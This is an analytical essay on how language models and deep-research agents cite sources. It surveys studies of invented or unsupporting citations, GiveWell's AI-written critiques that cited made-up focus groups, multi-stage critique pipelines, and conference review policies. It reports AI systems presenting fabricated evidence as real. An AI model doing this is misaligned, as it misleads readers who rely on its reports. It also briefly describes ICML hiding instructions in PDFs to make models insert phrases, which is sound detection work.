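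SourceCheckup, a program for testing medical answers, generates medical questions, collects models' answers, and checks separately whether the cited sources exist and whether they support each statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first report on the program, found that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search invented no addresses, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that its references did not support.

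GPT-4 with search also gave no source in over 20% of its responses, although the prompt asked for sources. The models without search gave at least one in more than 99% of theirs. In a critique, a missing source is better than a fabricated one, because the reader can see at once that there is nothing to check.

SourceCheckup uses a language model to judge whether sources support statements, so its verdicts needed checking. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* reports that doctors reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the program had flagged as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported, a precision of 95%. This check doesn't measure how many unsupported statements the program missed.

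*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version, covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$), yet about half of the responses were. Finding one unsupported statement in a response is therefore a reason to check the others more carefully.

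Switching search on does not guarantee that a model uses it. *GhostCite* tested 13 models with search on and off. For DeepSeek's model and Hunyuan, the share of invalid citations over all runs with search on was almost the same as with search off. Either search did not help these two models much, or they used it in only a small part of the runs. The instructions may explain why a model would not search, since it can supply the required number of references from memory even when it has a search tool.

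### Invented links in deep-research reports

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* suggests that agents that search for many minutes cite less reliably than chatbots that search once. The paper counts a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine had never archived it. By this test, 10.7% of the links from two deep-research agents were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% of those from eight models with ordinary search.

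The pooled figure combines two agents with very different rates. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the links. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rates of six of the eight ordinary search models, so a high rate is not inherent to deep research. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to pages it has visited, but they couldn't verify this.

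The comparison within Google's products is more informative because the underlying model is the same. With ordinary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 4.8% of its links. As a deep-research agent, it gave an average of 113 links per question, including many more real sources, but 13.3% of its links were fabricated.

These rates are less certain than they look, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. The paper calls its figures conservative lower bounds, but acknowledges in a footnote that missing archive copies inflate the count.

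The researchers also built a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether a link works and looks for an archived copy if it doesn't. Models could call it while writing and replace links that failed:

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is a large improvement from a check that takes little computation. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, improved much less because it kept proposing links that the program had already rejected. The program also couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. A model can pass the test by substituting any live page, so a working link doesn't mean the page supports the claim.

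### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested that support directly. They had 14 models act as research agents with web search, using questions from two existing benchmarks, and extracted each claim together with its link. Software tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. Here are the results for eight of the models:

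| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

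For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A reader who checks only that the link opens and the title looks relevant would approve most of the citations that don't support their claims.

The last column gives the share of claims that the judge found the cited page supported, and some of the claims that failed may still be true. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the matter uncertain. The extraction rules may also have lowered the scores. They treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so the model's own reasoning could fail because the linked page did not support it. For the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the same limit applied to the fact test, some claims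 may have failed because the evidence came later on the page.

The sample may also be smaller than it seems. The paper mentions 130 questions, but several reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions per model and fit 30 exactly. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The ranking of individual models is therefore of limited use, but the gap between the rates of working links and supported facts is too large and consistent to be a product of the method.

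Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute this to information overload, in which a model combining many passages confuses where each piece of information came from. Alternatively, a model with more material may make more specific claims, which are harder to support. GPT-5.4's decline may also be less steep than it appears. It scored 47.7% in the main test, where the commercial models made 73 or more tool calls, so the 16.7% may be partly noise.

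A longer search can be more useful even if a smaller share of its claims is supported. Suppose a short search yields 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and a long one yields 100, with 40 supported. The long search finds five times as many supported claims, but the reader has to sort them from 60 unsupported ones instead of 2. That makes it a poor choice for a critique whose readers will check only a few sources, but a reasonable one if somebody will check them all.

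### Errors between the stages

Hirsch and colleagues traced where the errors in such reports begin. They studied three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, in which several models pass material along a chain. A *searcher* extracts or summarises what the search engine returns, a *researcher* combines this into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a *reporter* that writes the chapters.

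Their method compares each model's output with the input that this model received, instead of with the original web pages. A sentence counts as a hallucination if the input doesn't fully support it. If the input does support it, the software checks whether the supporting text had citations and whether the new sentence kept them. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or passages with any of these faults:

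| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems were fairly reliable when they worked on a single document. AI-Q's searcher made many more mistakes in its summaries than the other two systems' searchers because it summarised all the results of a query together, while they summarised one page at a time. The researcher models, which also combined several documents, did badly in all three systems. In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, so about 56% of the sentences sampled from its notes went beyond the material it had been given.

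Not all of these mistakes reached the reader. In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors, mostly by dropping citations or giving incomplete ones, and about 31% of all the errors were hallucinations. The share of supported sentences was 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model at every stage. Nearly all of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it.

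In some cases, the searcher invented a claim and the later models repeated it. The last model in such a chain reports its input accurately, so comparing the final report only with the notes it was based on would miss the error.

The evidence is limited because the tests covered only 20 questions and a language model made the judgements, which matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. AI-Q and MS-Agent also used weaker models for the earlier stages, and TrajectoryKit used a small one throughout, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of model strength. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength matters more than design.

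Two changes to AI-Q, tested on 50 questions, each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering report quality. One gave the orchestrator the copied passages in place of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction to the prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The standard errors are around 4 percentage points, so the gain could be partly chance, but copying passages through the chain adds little overhead and fits the table's results for single documents.

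### When the retrieved source is wrong

A system can retrieve a page, cite it correctly and still repeat a falsehood, because the web already contains false references. Suppose a researcher writing a genuine paper on school health asked a chatbot for references and pasted in "Okello and Brandt (2023)", a trial that never took place. A model searching for evidence on abandoned glasses finds that paper, reports the trial and cites the paper as its source. Even the strict design would accept the citation, because the identifier belongs to a real document whose text supports the sentence.

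Each new page that mentions a false reference makes later searches more likely to find that reference, and Tay's test of ChatGPT showed that a model may treat such a mention as proof that the work exists. Library software can also make an invented work look real. Some journal and e-book platforms automatically link each entry in a reference list to the reader's library, and for an invented work the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

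Tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind search curated indexes like Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex instead of the open web. This offers some protection because these indexes mostly hold records of works that exist. But a paper that exists can still be worthless, for example because it came from a paper mill or because a model wrote all of it, including false references.

The simplest defence is for the system to cite a study only if it has retrieved the study's own text. If it has retrieved a paper that mentions Okello and Brandt's trial, it should search for the trial itself, and leave the trial out if the search fails.

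A source that exists and supports a claim may still be unreliable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes this distinction and lists study design, date, population and institutional authority among the things to consider. Automatic tests barely cover reliability so far. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

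### Grey literature

Retrieval can only ground a claim in documents that the index contains. OpenScholar's 45 million papers are a good basis for an objection about published trials, but restricting the index to papers excludes health ministry recalls and focus group moderators' notes along with stray blog posts.

Under a strict citation rule, a critic that searches only papers can't cite any alert, real or invented, because its search returns no identifier for one. This is still an improvement, since the objection then appears without evidence and the reader knows to look for some. A looser system is more dangerous because, when the search returns papers on drug quality but no alert, the model may add the alert from memory and cite one of those papers as its source.

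An open web search can find public notices, but agencies move and withdraw their pages, and health links seem especially likely to break. In the audit of cited links, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4% in mathematics. That audit would count an agency notice as hallucinated if it had moved without leaving an archived copy, even if the model had retrieved the address correctly.

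For evidence like this, supplying the documents is often better than relying on a search. The titles of the WHO's 60 or so alerts since 2016 would fit on a few pages. A model with the complete list in its prompt can check that benzathine penicillin is not on it, whereas a web search that finds nothing does not rule out an alert. A charity can also index its own programme files, donor reports and interview notes, and give every passage an identifier. Neither measure helps with notes that another organisation has never released, and a critic should not claim to know what those notes contain.

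How well agents cite private collections is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues tested only web search and exclude internal documents from their conclusions.

### The step that retrieval did not cover

Retrieval did not keep fabricated evidence out of GiveWell's AI-written critiques. An agent searched the web and wrote a literature overview, but the critiques that a model wrote afterwards included made-up focus groups and alerts.

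GiveWell's published account does not establish whether the model could search while it wrote the critique. If it couldn't, any evidence beyond the supplied documents had to come from memory. If it could, it either didn't search for the focus groups or cited them without having found them. The systems discussed above show that both can happen.

The error could also have come from the overview. Deep-research reports contain unsupported claims, and a critic that didn't verify its input would have repeated them, as the later models did in the chains that Hirsch and colleagues traced. The write-up doesn't mention any check for this. Searching the overview's 15–20 pages for "focus group" would take less than a minute and show whether the critic repeated the claim or introduced it.

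Whichever explanation is right, the text that a model wrote from a grounded summary was not itself grounded. GiveWell had asked for points that went beyond the sources, so the overview would, almost by definition, lack the evidence for a successful one. For example, an overview of chlorination research is unlikely to discuss how district officials decide whether to pay for pipes. To support an objection about those decisions, somebody had to run a new search after the model had thought of the objection.

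## How should a critique be produced and reviewed?

GiveWell's model had to generate new objections and support them in the same text. Separating these tasks removes much of the opportunity to invent sources. One step is to propose weaknesses without citing anything, another is to search for evidence for and against each weakness, and a person decides what to do about each one.

### Proposing without citing

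In the reading-glasses example, the model would first read the charity's report and write something like "Children may stop wearing the glasses within a year, in which case the report overstates the benefit. A follow-up count would settle it." This names no trial and gives no percentage. A model may add a figure such as "two-thirds of pupils" anyway, so the instructions should forbid figures and named studies, and somebody should delete any that remain.

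In the second step, the system uses a search tool in a new session to look for evidence both that children abandon their glasses and that they keep them. It is allowed to report that it found neither. This option is essential because a system that must cite a source for every objection may cite one that doesn't support the point.

Leaving out evidence at first also makes the objections easier to rank fairly. Readers will probably take an objection more seriously if it cites "two-thirds of pupils in a 2023 trial", and that extra attention is a mistake if the trial is invented.

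Some questions in GiveWell's prompt suit a proposal step, such as "What would someone from the target community say about why this won't work?" Imagining a villager's answer is harmless in a brainstorm, but a model that also has to sound well supported might present that answer as a focus group finding. Nobody has tested whether the Kenya and Malawi focus groups arose this way.

### The six-stage pipeline

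When GiveWell published its results in January 2026, it invited readers to try other methods on its reports. An AI architect who posts as Tsondo built a chain of model calls and described it in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*. He argues that GiveWell's trouble came from giving one model all the material and asking for everything in one pass. His pipeline has six stages:

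| Stage | Job |
|---|---|
| Decomposer | Divides the review into separate lines of inquiry |
| Investigators | Propose objections, with one investigator for each line of inquiry |
| Verifier | Checks every factual claim and citation |
| Quantifier | Runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how far an objection could move the result |
| Adversarial pair | Challenges the objections that remain |
| Synthesizer | Combines the survivors into a report |

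Each investigator gets a short file stating what is in scope, which data GiveWell uses, which adjustments it already makes and what not to re-examine. This should prevent complaints about data that GiveWell never used, but if the file names the wrong data source, the investigator has no way to notice.

The post describes the verifier as checking citations, which suggests that the investigators may have supplied some. In a later comment, Tsondo says that the investigators propose hypotheses without citing evidence and that the verifier then searches for it. He calls this the key change.

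The quantifier addresses the unsupported "15–25%" estimates that GiveWell complained about, because it has to show which number in the spreadsheet changes and by how much. For the glasses programme, it could calculate the lost benefit if a third of pupils stopped wearing their glasses, but it could not establish whether a third of them do. It also takes some work to set up, because Tsondo had to write separate rules for reading each of GiveWell's data sets.

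He first tried the pipeline on water chlorination, for about $30 in model fees. The investigators produced 31 critiques, of which 30 passed the verifier and 28 also survived the adversarial pair. He reports no hallucinations and a "signal rate" of about 90%, compared with 15–30% for GiveWell. In a later comment, he reports rates of 84% for water, 100% for bed nets and 82% for seasonal malaria drugs, again with no hallucinated citations. He doesn't explain there why the rate for water is lower than in the first trial.

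### Do the results hold up?

GiveWell's 15% is the share of critiques that its researchers thought might matter, whereas Tsondo's signal rate is the share that survived his own filters, and he assessed the output himself. GiveWell's researchers might well set aside most of the 28 surviving critiques as irrelevant or already covered.

The result for bed nets is suspicious. GiveWell has studied nets more thoroughly than almost anything else it funds, and its own AI critics rarely found anything new to say about them, so a filter that rejects nothing on that subject is probably too lenient. Tsondo acknowledges that the 90% pass rate on water may partly reflect permissive filters. He could test this by adding ten objections he knows are false and counting how many the filters remove.

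The claim of no hallucinations is more believable, because a model that cites nothing while brainstorming can't invent a citation at that point. But the post doesn't mention anyone checking the sources by hand. Even if 10% of the sources were invented, someone who checked one from each of the 28 critiques would have about a one in twenty chance of finding only real ones. Real sources can also fail to support the claims attached to them, as often happens in deep-research reports.

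For comparison, he says GiveWell had "multiple" hallucinations per run, but GiveWell published no count per run and identified only one invented source in the water critiques.

One commenter pointed out that GiveWell's baseline came from GPT and Tsondo's results from Claude, and asked how he could tell whether the new model or the new method had helped. Tsondo replied that the framing of the question matters much more than the model, that any decent model would have given the same result, and that Claude's main advantage was in writing and running code. He may be right, but he reports no test of this. A simple test would be to run GiveWell's original prompt on the same version of Claude.

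Another commenter worried that GiveWell's analysis had leaked into the pipeline, either through the model's training or because the agents read it while searching. Tsondo answered that the model's training data ended too early to include it and that the verifier did not look at GiveWell. However, his inputs included the AI critiques GiveWell had published. He says he used them to filter for novelty and compare results, and that the pipeline generated its critiques independently.

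Any leak would mainly affect his claim to have found new problems. He lists four critical findings on water, including that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine. GiveWell's AI critic had already raised this, as he notes, so his pipeline added only a source and a link to the spreadsheet.

He also found the same weaknesses in all three areas, such as using a fixed number for something that changes over time, like how consistently people use a product. The same prompts produced all three sets of critiques, so the repetition may reflect the prompts as much as GiveWell's models, although he describes the patterns as having appeared independently. He accepts that GiveWell may have made some of these choices deliberately.

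GiveWell's response gives the general approach some support. GiveWell had suspected that a more complex workflow would bring marginal gains, but an employee wrote under Tsondo's post that it had since built a multi-agent system that performed better than its original method. Most of the agents play different red-teaming "personas", and a few stages handle quality control. The people who changed their minds know the programmes and had no stake in Tsondo's pipeline. However, the employee gave no figures and didn't mention whether the new system invents fewer sources.

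### When to ask for sources

GiveWell tried asking for heavy citations in the first output, but the critiques were worse, presumably because the prompt contained too many instructions. So the researchers read the critiques first and then, in the same chat, requested sources only for the ones they found credible.

This was an impression from trial and error, and GiveWell thinks it should try again because newer models follow complicated instructions better. Still, the impression fits the case for separating the jobs. GiveWell and Tsondo both generate objections before looking for evidence, but GiveWell's researchers chose the promising objections before anyone looked for sources, while Tsondo's pipeline searches for sources before a person sees anything.

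The order of steps in GiveWell's procedure reduces the amount of checking, and an automatic search takes so little effort that it makes sense to run one on every objection. The procedure's weakness was asking the model about its sources in the same chat, since a model's answers about its own sources are unreliable. A separate search can find real evidence, including evidence against the objection.

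GiveWell also found that the AI was "not helpful for filtering its own results". Telling the model to check each point against the report reduced the repetition but didn't end it. This is a reason to doubt any pipeline in which models do all the filtering, though a verifier with a search tool can draw on more evidence than a model rereading its own list.

### What a useful critique costs

GiveWell estimates that each report takes about 75 minutes of staff time, 15 to gather material and run the prompts and about an hour to review the output. If a run produces $n$ critiques, a share $u$ of them useful, and takes $T$ minutes, the time per useful critique is

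$$\frac{T}{n\,u}$$

With 15 critiques, this gives 33 minutes at GiveWell's earlier rate of 15% and 17 minutes at its later guess of 30%. An hour for 15 critiques is only four minutes each, which is enough to judge relevance but not to trace sources. Suppose a proper source check takes another ten minutes per critique:

| Procedure | Minutes per useful critique at 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 33 | 17 |
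| Review, then check sources for the useful critiques | 43 | 27 |
| Review, and check sources for all 15 | 100 | 50 |

The ten minutes is a guess, and it is far too low for a focus group, since somebody may have to write to several organisations and wait for replies. But the table shows why judging relevance first is worthwhile. It also shows that a lenient filter saves little time, since reading Tsondo's 28 surviving critiques instead of all 31, at four minutes each, would save 12 minutes.

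Whether the time is well spent depends on whether a point must be new to be useful. Without the seasonal malaria drugs, for which GiveWell ran three variations, the other five reports would have taken about 375 minutes. They yielded 14 points worth pursuing, or one for every 27 minutes. Only six of those points were new to GiveWell, so each new point would have taken about an hour.

GiveWell hasn't compared using AI critiques with giving its researchers the same time to read the literature. One staff member's impression was that AI critiques were worthwhile for less-studied areas such as syphilis treatment, but not for bed nets or vaccinations. The same person expected a first AI pass to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

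### A good point with invented evidence

If the source turns out to be invented but the objection is still plausible, the reviewer should keep the objection as a hypothesis and return to the probability they would have given it without the source. Suppose a researcher thought there was a 20% chance that free chlorine dispensers delay piped water, and raised this to 60% after reading about the focus groups. On learning that the groups were invented, the researcher should return to 20%.

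Confidence in an objection shouldn't fall much below what it would be without the fabricated source. A model that never searched for evidence has given no information about whether any exists. A careful search that finds nothing can count slightly against the objection, though hardly at all if such evidence usually goes unpublished.

Returning to the old estimate is hard because people tend to remember a vivid detail after they have forgotten that it was false. It helps to rewrite the objection from scratch instead of just deleting the citation. For example, "Focus groups report that officials are postponing pipes" would become "Free dispensers might make officials less willing to pay for pipes. We have no evidence on this yet. Ask district water officers." The invented source belongs in a separate note, so that a colleague who finds it in an old draft doesn't put it back.

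The hypothesis then has to be prioritized against every other untested idea. GiveWell decided the piped-water question deserved interviews, but a less important worry with no real evidence could reasonably wait.

### Automatic checks on reviews

Conferences have built larger systems with several stages of checking, but these don't always check whether claims are true. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that commented on human reviews for ICLR 2025. Two models suggested improvements to a review, a third merged the suggestions, a fourth criticised them and a fifth formatted the result. The reviewer could then revise the review or ignore the advice.

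The feedback had to pass four automatic tests before the reviewer saw it. It had to make constructive suggestions, address the reviewer, do more than restate the review, and have the right format. If it failed, the system tried once more. The system withheld feedback on 829 reviews because it failed the tests, and sent feedback on 18,946. None of the four tests, as Thakkar and colleagues describe them, looks up a source or compares a claim with the paper, although the researchers present them as a way to reduce the risk of hallucination.

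The fourth model contributed more to accuracy. Its instructions were to check every factual claim and confirm that every quotation appeared word for word in the paper. The system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood something, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. This strict evidence rule led to fewer comments, which is a reasonable trade-off in a critique too.

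The feedback often included advice to be more specific, for instance by naming the earlier papers that made a submission unoriginal. This advice is good for a conscientious reviewer, but a hurried one might ask a chatbot for the names. In one published example, a reviewer responded by adding two references. The tests did not cover the revised reviews, and Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback led to any invented references. The experiment ran in late 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

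The AAAI-26 pilot had an AI system write a full review of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the significance stage, the model could search the web, with instructions to cite only published, peer-reviewed work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and incomplete citations, and revised it.

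A second model, o4-mini, then checked for problems such as offensive language, bias or missing sections, and people reviewed what it flagged. o4-mini was not given the paper, so it could not have caught a false statement about the paper.

The organisers also checked references, and their result is the most direct evidence so far that an AI critic can cite outside work without inventing it. They ran GPTZero's software on 100 randomly chosen reviews containing 1,356 citations. It accepted 1,346, marked eight as uncertain and flagged two as fake. People then checked those ten and found that all the works existed. The two flagged as fake were a technical manual and a paper cited with the wrong venue.

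GPT-5 gave nearly 14 citations per review when it had search and was told to list references, but almost none in the closed-book test by Żurawicki and colleagues. The rule about published work probably also helped, because published work is easy to find and match, but the rule would exclude the grey literature that an organisation like GiveWell needs.

The check could have missed invented references, because people looked only at the ten citations that the software flagged, and the same company's software missed 28% of faulty references in the *CiteAudit* test. Even if 3% of all the reviews (about 700) contained an invented reference, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The organisers checked whether the cited works existed, but not whether they supported the reviewers' points. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews as somewhat more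 likely than human ones to contain technical errors, although they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria.

Biswas and colleagues also provide better evidence than Tsondo's post that dividing up the work improves a critique. They planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, and a single prompt found 43%. Some of the gain may come from the extra computing that several stages use. The comparison also leaves out false complaints, so it can't show whether the staged reviews were more accurate overall.

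The last step can drop errors that an earlier stage caught. When the planted error concerned a paper's significance, the significance stage caught it 53% of the time, but the final review mentioned it only 45% of the time. Anyone who uses a synthesizer should therefore keep the earlier outputs, as the AAAI organisers did, and check them for objections that the summary dropped.

### Rules for human reviewers

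Conferences also have rules for reviewers who use AI. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose AI use and held them responsible for any resulting falsehoods or hallucinations. It could reject the papers of reviewers who posted hallucinated references, and it planned to remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flagged their work as poor.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use models to understand a paper and related work and to polish their reviews. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* reports that even the permissive policy did not let reviewers ask a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, which rules out the proposal step described above. The restriction makes sense where authors are entitled to a human expert's judgement, but an organisation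 criticising its own research has no such obligation.

ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under both policies. The conference told area chairs to report hallucinations as a possible sign that a reviewer had delegated the entire review to a model.

ICML's enforcement was severe, but it targeted reviewers' use of AI rather than invented references. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) announces that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would make a model put particular phrases in its review, and people confirmed each case. This can catch a reviewer who gives the PDF to a chatbot, but not one who only asks a chatbot for further reading, as Bauwens's reviewer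 may have done.

These rules can apply only after someone notices an invented reference. Checking every reference centrally would take a lot of work. At the rates Żurawicki and colleagues found for human reviewers, ICLR's 76,139 reviews would contain roughly 8,500 formal references, and about 5,500 of them would fail a database lookup and need a search by hand. It would be easier to have reviewers link to every outside work they mention and give the sentence or page number that supports their point. Most reviewers would have to do this for only one or two works, and the author or area chair could then open the link.
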